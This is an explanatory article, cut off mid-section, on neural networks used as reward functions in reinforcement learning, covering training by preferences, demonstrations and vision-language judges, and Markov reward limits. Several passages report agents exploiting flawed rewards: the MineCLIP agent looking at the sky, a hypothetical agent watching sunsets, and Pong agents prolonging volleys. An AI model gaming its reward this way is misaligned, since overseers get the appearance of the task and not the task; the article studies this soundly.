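# Learned reward functions: neural networks that score an agent's past observations in place of hand-written objectives

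## What does it mean for a neural network to be the reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward next time. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Traditionally, a programmer writes it as code, for instance one point for winning a game and minus one for losing. A learned reward function replaces that code with a neural network, which takes a record of the agent's recent observations and returns a score. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever scores well.

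Developers use learned reward functions because success at many tasks is easy to recognise but hard to define in writing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but there is no obvious formula for it. Learned rewards are now common in robotics. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) categorises 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge what a robot has done.

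### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, chooses an action a_t and gets a reward r_t. The observation is whatever the agent's sensors deliver, such as a camera image. The state is the full condition of the environment, and observations usually reveal only part of it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze whose camera shows only what is ahead. An image of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different action. The sequence of past observations and actions is called the history.

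The part of the agent that chooses actions is the policy. Its target is the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. The action that earns the most reward now can lead to a lower return. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that relays phone signals to a crowd. Hovering over the crowd earns high reward now, but if the battery is low, the mission soon fails, and flying off to recharge may bring the larger return. Agents therefore often also learn a value function, which estimates the return they can expect from a given situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes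 reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures performance over the long run.

The reward function is a small component with a very large effect. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero gets better at winning when it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but swapping the two signs would make it get better at losing, with no change to the learning algorithm.

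The reward function's input matters much more here than whether the environment sends the reward or the agent computes it, a point on which textbooks differ. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) points out that theorists commonly write reward as a function of the state, but in the real world it always depends on an observation of the state, and that observation can be wrong. A programmer who builds a simulated game can avoid this limit because the entire state is in the computer's memory.

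### A fire to keep burning

The designers of a first-person survival game might want an agent that keeps a campfire burning. If the game stores an internal variable, "fire lit", they can easily write the reward by hand: 1 when the variable is true and 0 when it is false. This reward stays correct whether the agent faces the fire, turns its back on it or walks away.

Now suppose that the reward function cannot read the variable, as is normal for a physical robot. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge rewards that read the state directly to be practical mainly in simulations and specially instrumented settings, because elsewhere the relevant quantities are noisy, incomplete or unavailable. In the game, a reward network has to work from what a player would have: the pixels on the screen, the crackling from the speakers and the health reading.

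The example is invented, but its parts exist. *Agents that Listen* (Hegde, Kanervisto and Petrenko, 2021) extended a simulator based on the shooter Doom to give agents raw audio along with images. The closest complete system is in *MineDojo* (2022), which is built on the game Minecraft. Its reward network, MineCLIP, takes the last 16 frames of the agent's first-person view and a sentence, such as an instruction to hunt a cow, and returns a score for how well they match.

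*MineDojo* also compared this network with hand-written rewards computed from the simulator's internal state. Across eight tasks with a precise success condition, the difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). But eight tasks is a small sample, and results on individual tasks differed widely. Agents with the MineCLIP reward succeeded at hunting cows in 83.5% of episodes, against 48.3% with the hand-written reward, and at shearing sheep in 12.1%, against 52.3%. On these eight tasks the MineCLIP agents also got a bonus from the game when they succeeded, so the network supplied only part of the reward. The network supplied the entire reward on four other tasks, including digging a hole and laying a carpet, which had no hand-written reward.

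### From a window of observations to one number

For the campfire agent, the reward network is a function of the last k observations:

r_t = f_θ(o_{t−k+1}, …, o_t)

Each o holds an image, a snippet of sound and a health reading. The k consecutive observations form the window, whose length a later section discusses. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, often millions of numbers. Earlier training sets these weights, and they stay fixed once the agent starts learning. After every step, the window slides forward by one observation and the network returns a new reward.

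Published systems vary this form in small ways. Christiano and colleagues defined reward as a function of an observation and an action, but in their Atari experiments they used the preceding four observations, and they noted that a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, could cover the entire sequence. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), left out the action because including it brought no improvement. Many robot reward models, like MineCLIP, also take a description of the task as input. The campfire agent has only one task, so the network's weights can encode it without that input. In "The Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton proposed a broader version in which a network takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment and outputs a single reward, which the user's guidance can adjust (quoted in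 *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*).

The network first encodes each sense in a window separately. An image encoder turns a grid of pixels into a short list of numbers, called features, that represent things like shapes and colours. A sound encoder does the same for the audio. Health is already a single number and needs only rescaling. The network then joins these lists end to end to form one combined description of each step in the window. *Visual Prediction of Priors for Articulated Object Interaction* (2020) used this layout for a robot that handles objects with moving parts. One encoder processes images, another processes the parameters of the action, and a final network maps the joined encodings to a reward.

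The second stage combines the descriptions over time. *MineDojo* tried two methods. The first averages the features of all 16 frames, which is fast but ignores their order, so a clip of a fire flaring up would get the same score if it were played in reverse. The second passes the features through two transformer layers, which can use order, and it generally gave the better reward signal. Encoding frames one at a time also saves computation, because when the window slides forward the encoder processes only the newest frame and reuses stored features for the rest.

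The last stage reduces everything to one number. For MineCLIP, this number measures how well the features of the video match those of the sentence. The Atari follow-up used a simpler design. Four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels pass through four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then through a layer of 64 units, after which the network outputs a scalar.

### A toy calculation

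A real network's features carry no labels and number in the hundreds. For the campfire, suppose that there are just three, each between 0 and 1: flame visible, crackle audible and health. The final layer multiplies them by the weights 2, 1 and 1.5, adds the results and applies a bias of −2.5. With the agent sitting in front of a good fire, the features are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8:

r = 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.8 − 2.5 = 1.2

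Suppose someone puts out the fire, hangs a picture of a fire in front of the agent and plays a recording of crackling wood. If the picture and the recording produce the same features, the reward is again 1.2. The network has not malfunctioned. It scores its inputs, not the world, and the same inputs to its last layer must produce the same output. The hand-written reward falls to 0 because it is computed from the variable that changed.

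| Situation | Flame | Crackle | Health | Reward network | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire burning in front of the agent | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Picture and recording, no fire | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Fire burning behind the agent | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 |
| No fire | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |

The fire behind the agent's back shows that the network can err in both directions. The fire is real but scores −0.6 because the flame is out of view, and the score does not show that evidence is missing. Current systems have the same weakness. Liang and colleagues tested 27 robot evaluators on real videos, some of which lacked the camera view needed to judge the task, and none of the evaluators signalled that the view was missing.

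A score of 1.2 may mean little by itself. If a network has learned only from comparisons of the form "this clip is better than that one", the absolute scale of its scores is arbitrary, as the Atari follow-up notes. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their network's outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the agent.

### Reward network, policy, value function, world model

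A modern agent may contain several neural networks that are easy to confuse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the reward model, which learns what to achieve, from the policy, which learns how to achieve it. The policy outputs actions, while the reward model outputs only a score. Because the two are separate, developers can use the same reward model with a more capable agent.

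The value function is harder to distinguish from the reward network, since both output high numbers when things go well. In the campfire example, suppose the fire has enough wood for ten more steps, health stays at 0.8, and there is no discounting. An agent that stays beside the fire for twenty steps gets 1.2 for each of the first ten and −1.3 for each of the last ten, a total of −1. An agent that leaves at once to fetch wood gets −1.3 for each of the five steps it is away, because it observes neither flame nor crackle. After it returns and feeds the fire, it gets 1.2 for each of the remaining fifteen steps, which brings its total to 11.5. The reward network gives the walk to the woodpile the same low score as a dead fire, but an accurate value function rates the walk highly, and training favours the policy that fetches wood.

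A network's architecture does not determine whether it computes a reward or a value. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a value network that takes the same input as the Atari reward network above, four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a predicted return for each available action. The two networks differ in what their outputs estimate. A value estimate has to change whenever the policy changes, because the return depends on what the agent will do next, whereas a reward network can stay as it is. In robotics, the name is not a reliable guide either, since Liang and colleagues found that methods called reward models return quantities as different as the probability of success, the share of the task completed and the expected return.

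A world model, which predicts what an agent will observe next, can also predict reward without being the reward function. The one in *Audio-Visual World Models* (2025) forecasts future images, two-channel sound and reward so that the agent can plan ahead. It learned to predict the reward from a separate formula based on the agent's distance to a sound source, and that formula remained the objective.

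### What a frozen network holds constant

Everitt and Hutter call a reward function "preprogrammed" if its designers build it before they launch the agent and do not update it afterwards, whether they wrote it by hand or trained it on data. A frozen reward network is preprogrammed in this sense. Freezing guarantees that a window that scored 1.2 on the first day of training scores 1.2 on the last, so designers can store a set of windows, inspect their scores and know that those scores will stay the same.

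They have no such guarantee about which windows the network will receive. The policy decides where the agent goes and looks, so as the policy changes, the network's inputs change with it. Leike and colleagues stress that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data. Suppose the designers of the campfire network used recordings of players who sat by their fires at night. Partway through training, the agent looks at an orange sunset, and the flame feature reads 0.8. With no crackle and health at 0.8, the reward is 0.3, well above the −1.3 for sitting in the dark. Training will then strengthen the habit of watching sunsets, even though the reward network's weights haven't changed.

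Something close to this has happened with MineCLIP. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023), researchers used the released version of the network to train an agent to hunt a chicken, and the agent tended to keep looking at the sky. They inferred from this behaviour that views of the sky can earn a high reward. They were presenting a rival reward model, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. If they are right, the agent could earn a high reward just by looking up, without interfering with its camera or deceiving anyone (both discussed later).

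The alternative is to keep retraining the network, as Christiano and colleagues did. People compared new clips of the agent's behaviour while it learned, and the network adjusted to their judgements. The same window could then score differently from one day to the next, so the researchers preferred learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward.

Chatbot developers use reward models of the same form, with a conversation as the history. The network receives the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as text and returns one number, typically once per finished reply. Reward models can also take inputs other than text. *Omni-Reward* (2025) evaluates them on tasks that span text, images, video and audio, and its own model scored much higher on text (85.8 on the project's benchmark) than on generated audio (66.4). As with the picture of the fire, a false answer that produces the same features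 as a correct one receives the same score.

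## How is a reward network trained?

A person could set the three weights in the campfire example by hand, but a network with millions of weights needs a training procedure to find them from evidence about which situations are good. That evidence can be the survival of simulated creatures, people's judgements of video clips, recordings of a task done well, or the general knowledge of a model pretrained on images and text. Using each source requires an assumption about what the evidence means, and where that assumption is wrong, the network learns the wrong scores.

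### Evolution

One of the earliest reward networks got its weights without any human judgement. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulated world of small creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited genes for two neural networks. The evaluation network took in the creature's sensory input and returned one number for how good its situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the creature's moves, starting from inherited weights that changed as the creature learned.

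The reward was the change in the evaluation E from one step to the next:

r_t = E(o_t) − E(o_{t−1})

Actions that raised E became more likely in similar situations, and those that lowered it became less likely. The campfire agent instead gets 1.2 for every step it spends beside the fire. If the campfire network were used as E, walking from darkness to the fire would earn 1.2 − (−1.3) = 2.5 in total, and sitting there afterwards would earn nothing.

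Natural selection took the place of a loss function. A creature whose evaluation network scored food highly learned to approach food, so it tended to live longer and leave more offspring, which inherited the same network with small random changes. If the network scored predators highly, the creature learned to approach them, and its genes tended to disappear. Ackley and Littman found that populations that could both evolve and learn survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that could only do one. When they ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit, it eventually died out.

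The method assumes that whatever helped a creature's ancestors survive is still worth pursuing. It also tests each creature as a whole, so survival is weak evidence that every inherited score is right. For example, if the inborn action network already makes a creature flee from predators, an evaluation network that gives predators high scores does little harm, and selection barely corrects it.

Animals have comparable innate reward circuits. A newborn mammal finds milk pleasant and burns painful without having to learn to. These evolved evaluations guide what it learns during its life. Like a reward network, they score what the senses detect, so saccharin tastes sweet although it provides no energy. But an animal's evaluations also change. Food is less rewarding after a meal, and one bout of food poisoning can make a favourite taste disgusting. A network with fixed weights can reproduce the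 first effect if hunger is one of its inputs, but it can reproduce the second only if its input goes back as far as the meal that caused the illness.

Evolution is slow because each test of an evaluation network takes an agent's full lifetime. Some later methods instead use gradient descent to adjust the reward according to how well the agent learns from it. The next section describes one of these methods.

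### Comparisons between clips

Human feedback is a more direct source of evidence. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the network so that its rewards would explain the person's choices. Christiano and colleagues made this a practical way to train deep reward networks, and chatbot developers later adopted the method, using two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips.

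Let R_A be the sum of the network's rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from pairwise comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If clip A totals 2.0 and clip B totals 1.0, the probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters.

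The loss for one comparison depends on the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen clip preferred)

If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss. When the person chose A, it pushes R_A up and R_B down with a strength of 0.27, the probability the network gave to the option the person rejected. When the person chose B, it pushes the other way with a strength of 0.73. The less probability the network gave to the person's answer, the more that answer changes the network.

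The person never says which moment made a clip better. If the fire goes out halfway through clip B and the person prefers clip A, that one answer only lowers the total for B. But over many comparisons, burning fires appear mostly in the winning clips and dead ones mostly in the losing clips, so the network reaches a low loss by scoring the two differently.

Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded any pair that the person could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. Without this limit, one careless click against a confident prediction could produce a very large loss.

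The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward inside it, regardless of when that reward occurs. The written instructions encouraged this by telling contractors to consider only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got into its situation. But people sometimes judge a clip by what they expect to follow. Someone who sees the campfire agent walking to the woodpile, for example, may prefer that clip because of what comes next. The network will then learn to reward the walk, which makes its output somewhat closer to a value function.

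Contractors compared clips throughout the agent's training. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and an average comparison took three to five seconds. The reward was the average of the outputs of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the contractors' answers. Software chose the pairs of clips for which the networks' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

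The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The reward network for the robotics tasks was small, with two layers of 64 units, and the Atari network was the one described in the previous section. Atari games display the score on the screen, so the researchers covered it with a black patch to make the network learn from the play instead of reading the score.

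With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the agent outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards it. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

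The more important test was a behaviour that had no reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour. Human feedback was also cheap. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

### When the comparisons come only from the beginning

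Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. In one that bears directly on frozen reward networks, they collected every comparison at the start of training, when the agent could do very little. The resulting rewards worked poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

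An untrained Pong player misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence about losing and little about winning. The comparisons did not cover the situations that the agent reached once it had improved. More careful judges would not have solved this problem, because the ablations already used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

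Designers training a reward network for a campfire-building task could easily make the mistake of using only clips from an untrained agent. If the agent has never lit a fire, its clips show only darkness, and the network cannot learn from them how a roaring fire differs from a dying one. The designers would need comparisons of clips from a range of skill levels before freezing the network.

Two further ablations show why the method uses comparisons and clips. In the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict each clip's true total reward, probably because those totals vary so widely in size. In Atari, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. In the robotics tasks, a comparison of clips also helped the network much more than a comparison of single frames. With very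 short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so a slightly longer clip took little extra effort.

### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of someone doing the task and infers a reward that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes demonstrations and preference comparisons as two ways to learn the same hidden reward function.

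The mathematics is similar too. In a common version called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and in an environment without randomness, the probability of a recorded trajectory τ, meaning one complete run of observations and actions, is:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and the sum in the denominator covers every possible trajectory τ′. The model therefore compares a demonstration with everything the agent could have done, rather than with a single alternative as the Bradley–Terry model does with clips. Minimising −log P(τ) raises the rewards along the recorded trajectory and lowers them along the trajectories that the network currently scores highest. Training takes a lot of computation because it must repeatedly calculate how an agent would behave under the latest rewards.

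The method assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task, or at least makes mistakes in a way the formula describes. Leike and colleagues point out that demonstrations require the user to know roughly how to produce the best behaviour, while a judge only has to recognise a good outcome. People cannot demonstrate some tasks at all, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Demonstrations can also be combined with comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the agent first imitated human play, and the reward network then trained on both kinds of data. Clips of the human player counted as better than clips of the agent.

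An adversarial discriminator avoids the sum over all possible trajectories. It is a classifier that receives a window of behaviour and estimates the probability D that the window came from the expert and not from the agent. Its loss is −log D for expert windows and −log(1 − D) for the agent's. The agent gets a higher reward for windows with a higher D, so it learns to look more like the expert, and the two networks train in alternation. With equal numbers of windows from both, the best possible discriminator outputs:

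D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent)

Here p_expert and p_agent are how often the expert and the agent produce that window. If the expert sits by a burning fire four times as often as the agent does, D is 0.8 for that situation. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes good behavior from bad. A discriminator therefore measures how the expert differs from one particular agent at one particular time. Freezing it is risky because its scores become less meaningful as the agent changes.

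### Success labels and the passage of time

A success classifier learns from windows that people have marked as success or failure. For the label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the predicted probability of success p, the usual loss is:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The agent receives p as its reward, or 1 whenever p exceeds a threshold. A classifier suits the campfire task because whether the fire is burning is a yes-or-no question. It relies on the window containing enough evidence to answer that question, and on the failures in the training data resembling those the agent will produce. If every negative example shows a dark fireplace, the network isn't trained to reject a picture of a fire.

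For longer tasks, a signal that arrives only at the end gives the agent little guidance along the way, so many robot reward networks predict progress. The easiest way to label progress is by time, because nobody has to label individual frames. If a recording of a successful attempt has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so a frame halfway through counts as half done. Zhang and colleagues criticise the assumption that progress is proportional to time, because real tasks contain waiting, careful alignment and sudden advances.

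Progress labels fit tasks that end, like closing a drawer. They would make no sense for the campfire, because keeping a fire alive has no end point and the last minute of a good recording is no better than the first.

### Scoring a video against an instruction

All the networks so far learn one task from data about that task. A vision-language model is a more general starting point. It is pretrained on huge collections of images and text, and it can answer questions about what it is shown. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that use such a model as a reward function without further training. These systems show the model a video, ask whether the robot has completed the task, and use the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

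Three projects from 2026 instead further trained a vision-language model to act as a judge. All three started from versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model from Alibaba, and all three had too few examples of failure. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations because researchers collect them to teach robots by imitation, and a judge trained only on successes doesn't learn to give low scores.

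Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with new instructions. If a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model can write a different instruction, such as putting the pepper on a shelf. Under that instruction, the video shows partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If the new instruction is to clean the pot, the video shows a complete failure. The researchers also cut successful videos short, so the robot appears to stop before finishing. A vision-language model then checked the new examples and discarded those whose scores did not fit the video.

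The resulting training set has about 45,000 examples, each pairing a video and an instruction with a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). It also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people scored robots' attempts at many tasks. The researchers trained two versions of the judge, with 4 and 8 billion weights. For each version, they kept the checkpoint with the smallest average error on separate validation episodes. Each judge gives one score for a finished attempt.

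Removing the invented failures from training raised the smaller judge's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 points, though the error hardly changed on RoboArena videos alone. Real failures from one type of robot were enough to train the network to judge that type, but not others.

Lee and colleagues then compared 22 vision-language models, including their own two, on 2,831 videos whose scores people had checked. The larger RoboReward model came first with an average error of 0.665 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811, and the smaller RoboReward model was fourth. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. The last-place model had an average error of 1.607. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so the ranking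 is weak evidence of which model would be the best judge today.

Errors also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one set of robot videos and 1.491 on another. The larger RoboReward model ranked first but had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot. Anyone who wants to use such a judge on a particular robot needs to test it on that robot.

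Lowering a reward network's error is useful only if it produces better agents. Lee and colleagues trained agents in three simulated tasks using reward networks of varying accuracy, and found that accuracy correlated strongly with the agents' success (r = 0.83). They then tried two tasks on a real robot arm, starting each time from a policy learned by imitation. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

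| Source of the reward | Average error on the benchmark | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | – | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the benchmark, and the improvement over the starting policy is too large to be luck. The gap between RoboReward and the human judge is less certain. On the monkey task, it is 10 successes versus 15.

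### Time order and failed attempts

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) based their labels on the time order of video frames. They took videos from 24 sources, including robots, simulations and people handling objects, and sampled each at eleven evenly spaced moments labelled 0.0 to 1.0. They used these frames to train three separate models. One estimates progress, one classifies whether the task is complete, and one compares two frames and identifies which is closer to the goal. They trained the first two to produce the correct answer as text. They trained the third on pairs of answers, using the order of the frames to mark one answer as preferred and the other as rejected.

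Extra training improved the progress judge only moderately. Its average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of estimates within 0.2 of the label rose from 42% to 51%. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, a program that always answered 0.5 would have a lower average error, 0.27, but it would be useless as a reward because an agent learns from differences between scores. When Wu and colleagues compared pairs of moments from simulated robot attempts, the judge put 80% of them in the right order. The extra training made practically no difference to judging whether a task was complete (69.4% correct, against 69.2%).

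In the real-robot experiment, researchers recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the progress judge scored them. The robot then learned by imitating these attempts rather than by trial and error, with high-scoring attempts counting for more. Success rates rose on all four tasks, including from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue from a box. Using scores from the original Qwen3-VL instead raised success on the tissue task to 95% but reduced it on the drawer task to 18%.

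Time labels do not measure how much progress a failed attempt made. For example, a robot that drops a cup in the last second has not completed 95% of the task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines time labels with comparisons between attempts. Its dataset contains more than a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot, including many failures that have no progress score. A successful attempt can be ranked above a failed attempt at the same task without scoring the failed one.

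Robometer adds three losses. The first trains the network to predict progress in every frame of a successful recording, where frame t of T is labelled t/T. The second trains it to predict success in each frame. The third is a comparison loss, in which the network is given two videos and one instruction and predicts which video carries it out better. The pairs contrast a success with a failure, the right task with a different one, or a normal video with a version that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, which prevents the network from relying on video length.

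Robometer's comparison loss trains a separate output that takes both videos and predicts which is better. The comparisons therefore affect the progress score only indirectly, through the layers that the outputs share. In the method that Christiano and colleagues used, the network has to predict the preferred clip from the sum of the rewards it gives each clip, so each comparison acts directly on the reward.

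Even so, the effect was large. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The test videos came from 976 attempts in settings absent from the training data. With progress labels alone, the score was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and including the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

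Another measure, whether scores rise steadily during successful videos, would not have shown this improvement. It stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions of Robometer. A network can do well on this measure by tracking elapsed time, whatever the robot is doing, so the test data needs to include failures as much as the training data does.

On a real robot arm, Robometer supplied the reward and also decided when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. The success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward's scores. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, a kind of error discussed in a later section.

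Wu and colleagues ran the only test of all three systems under the same conditions, using a set of simulated tasks on which the starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 58.9% with their own progress judge and 57.4% with Robometer, but lowered it to 53.4% with RoboReward. The simulator's own reward, computed from the true state, reached only 60.7%, which left little room for even a very good judge to improve on the starting policy. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. RoboReward was at a particular disadvantage because Lee and colleagues built it to score finished attempts, and this test required a new score every ten steps.

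## How much of the past does the network need to see?

A reward network can only score what its input contains, so its designers have to decide how much of the past to include. In standard theory, they don't need to include any. Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A Markov reward function likewise depends only on the current state, sometimes together with the action and the next state.

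A single observation rarely meets this standard. Even a photograph of a chessboard leaves out part of the state, because it does not show whether the king and rook have moved, and castling is allowed only if they have not. A full history always meets the standard, since it includes everything the agent observed. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) therefore define the state as the entire history, but they note that practical systems use something more compact.

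Suppose the campfire agent is standing at the woodpile, where it can neither see nor hear the fire, and its health is 0.8. In one history, it left a large fire five steps ago, with enough wood for ten more steps. In another, it left a heap of cold ash. The current frame is the same in both, so the toy network from the first section returns −1.3 either way, but the intended reward is 1 if the fire is still burning and 0 if it is out.

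Correct labels would not solve this problem. If the fire is burning in 70% of the training examples that show this frame, a single-frame network minimises its average squared error by outputting 0.7, even though the correct score is always 0 or 1. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) calls observations "aliased" when they look the same but follow from histories that require different actions. A policy without memory has to average over those actions, just as the reward network averages over the two scores.

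Repetition causes the same trouble in robotics. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that must pick up and place several objects. The first and second picks can look almost identical, although the robot has made more progress by the second. A longer input would help in both cases, but it would not always reveal the true state. For example, rain might have put out the large fire after the agent left.

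### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In the woodpile example, the history makes up for a variable that the network cannot read. For some tasks, a reward function needs the history even if it can read the entire state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. A reward function expresses the task if the returns it produces agree with the specification. For example, every acceptable policy must have a higher return than every unacceptable one. The paper proves that for each kind of specification, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

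Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. For example, suppose the agent feeds a campfire twice and should use one bundle of kindling and one log, in either order. The state records only whether this is the first or second feeding. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers: K₁ and L₁ for using kindling or a log the first time, and K₂ and L₂ for the second, with any discount included.

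| Choices | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Kindling, then log | Yes | K₁ + L₂ |
| Log, then kindling | Yes | L₁ + K₂ |
| Kindling twice | No | K₁ + K₂ |
| Log twice | No | L₁ + L₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to K₁ + L₁ + K₂ + L₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable returns therefore cannot both be higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. For instance, if K₁ and L₂ are 1 and the others are 0, kindling-then-log gets a return of 2, but log-then-kindling gets 0, which is less than the 1 for using either fuel twice.

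A reward that depends on the history solves this by giving 1 at the second feeding if the agent's two choices differ. Adding the first choice to the state would also work and make the reward Markov again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore describes the result as a limit on rewards that use the environment's given state space. In another example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. If the state contains only the agent's coordinates, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

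Some inexpressible tasks are of no practical interest. For example, no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, but those policies behave identically. To test how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, Markov rewards could express some sets but not all, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

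Besides using history, another way around the limit is to use a reward made up of several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a Markov reward of this kind can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Standard agents maximise a single number, however, so this solution requires a different kind of agent.

Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. An agent that can make only ten different observations has 10,000 possible four-step histories and 10 quadrillion possible sixteen-step histories. A network doesn't need to train on all of them, but it has to generalise across them.

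### Windows, recurrence and attention

The simplest form of memory is a fixed window of stacked frames, like the four that the Atari reward network receives. Four frames contain four times as many values as one, so the first layer requires more computation. More seriously, anything older than the window has no effect on the score. If the campfire network receives sixteen steps and a trip to the woodpile takes twenty, the last view of the fire drops out of the window before the agent gets back. Spacing the frames further apart covers more time with the same amount of computation, but a brief event can fall between them.

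A recurrent network instead keeps a summary m of everything so far and updates it at each step:

m_t = g(m_{t−1}, o_t)
r_t = f(m_t)

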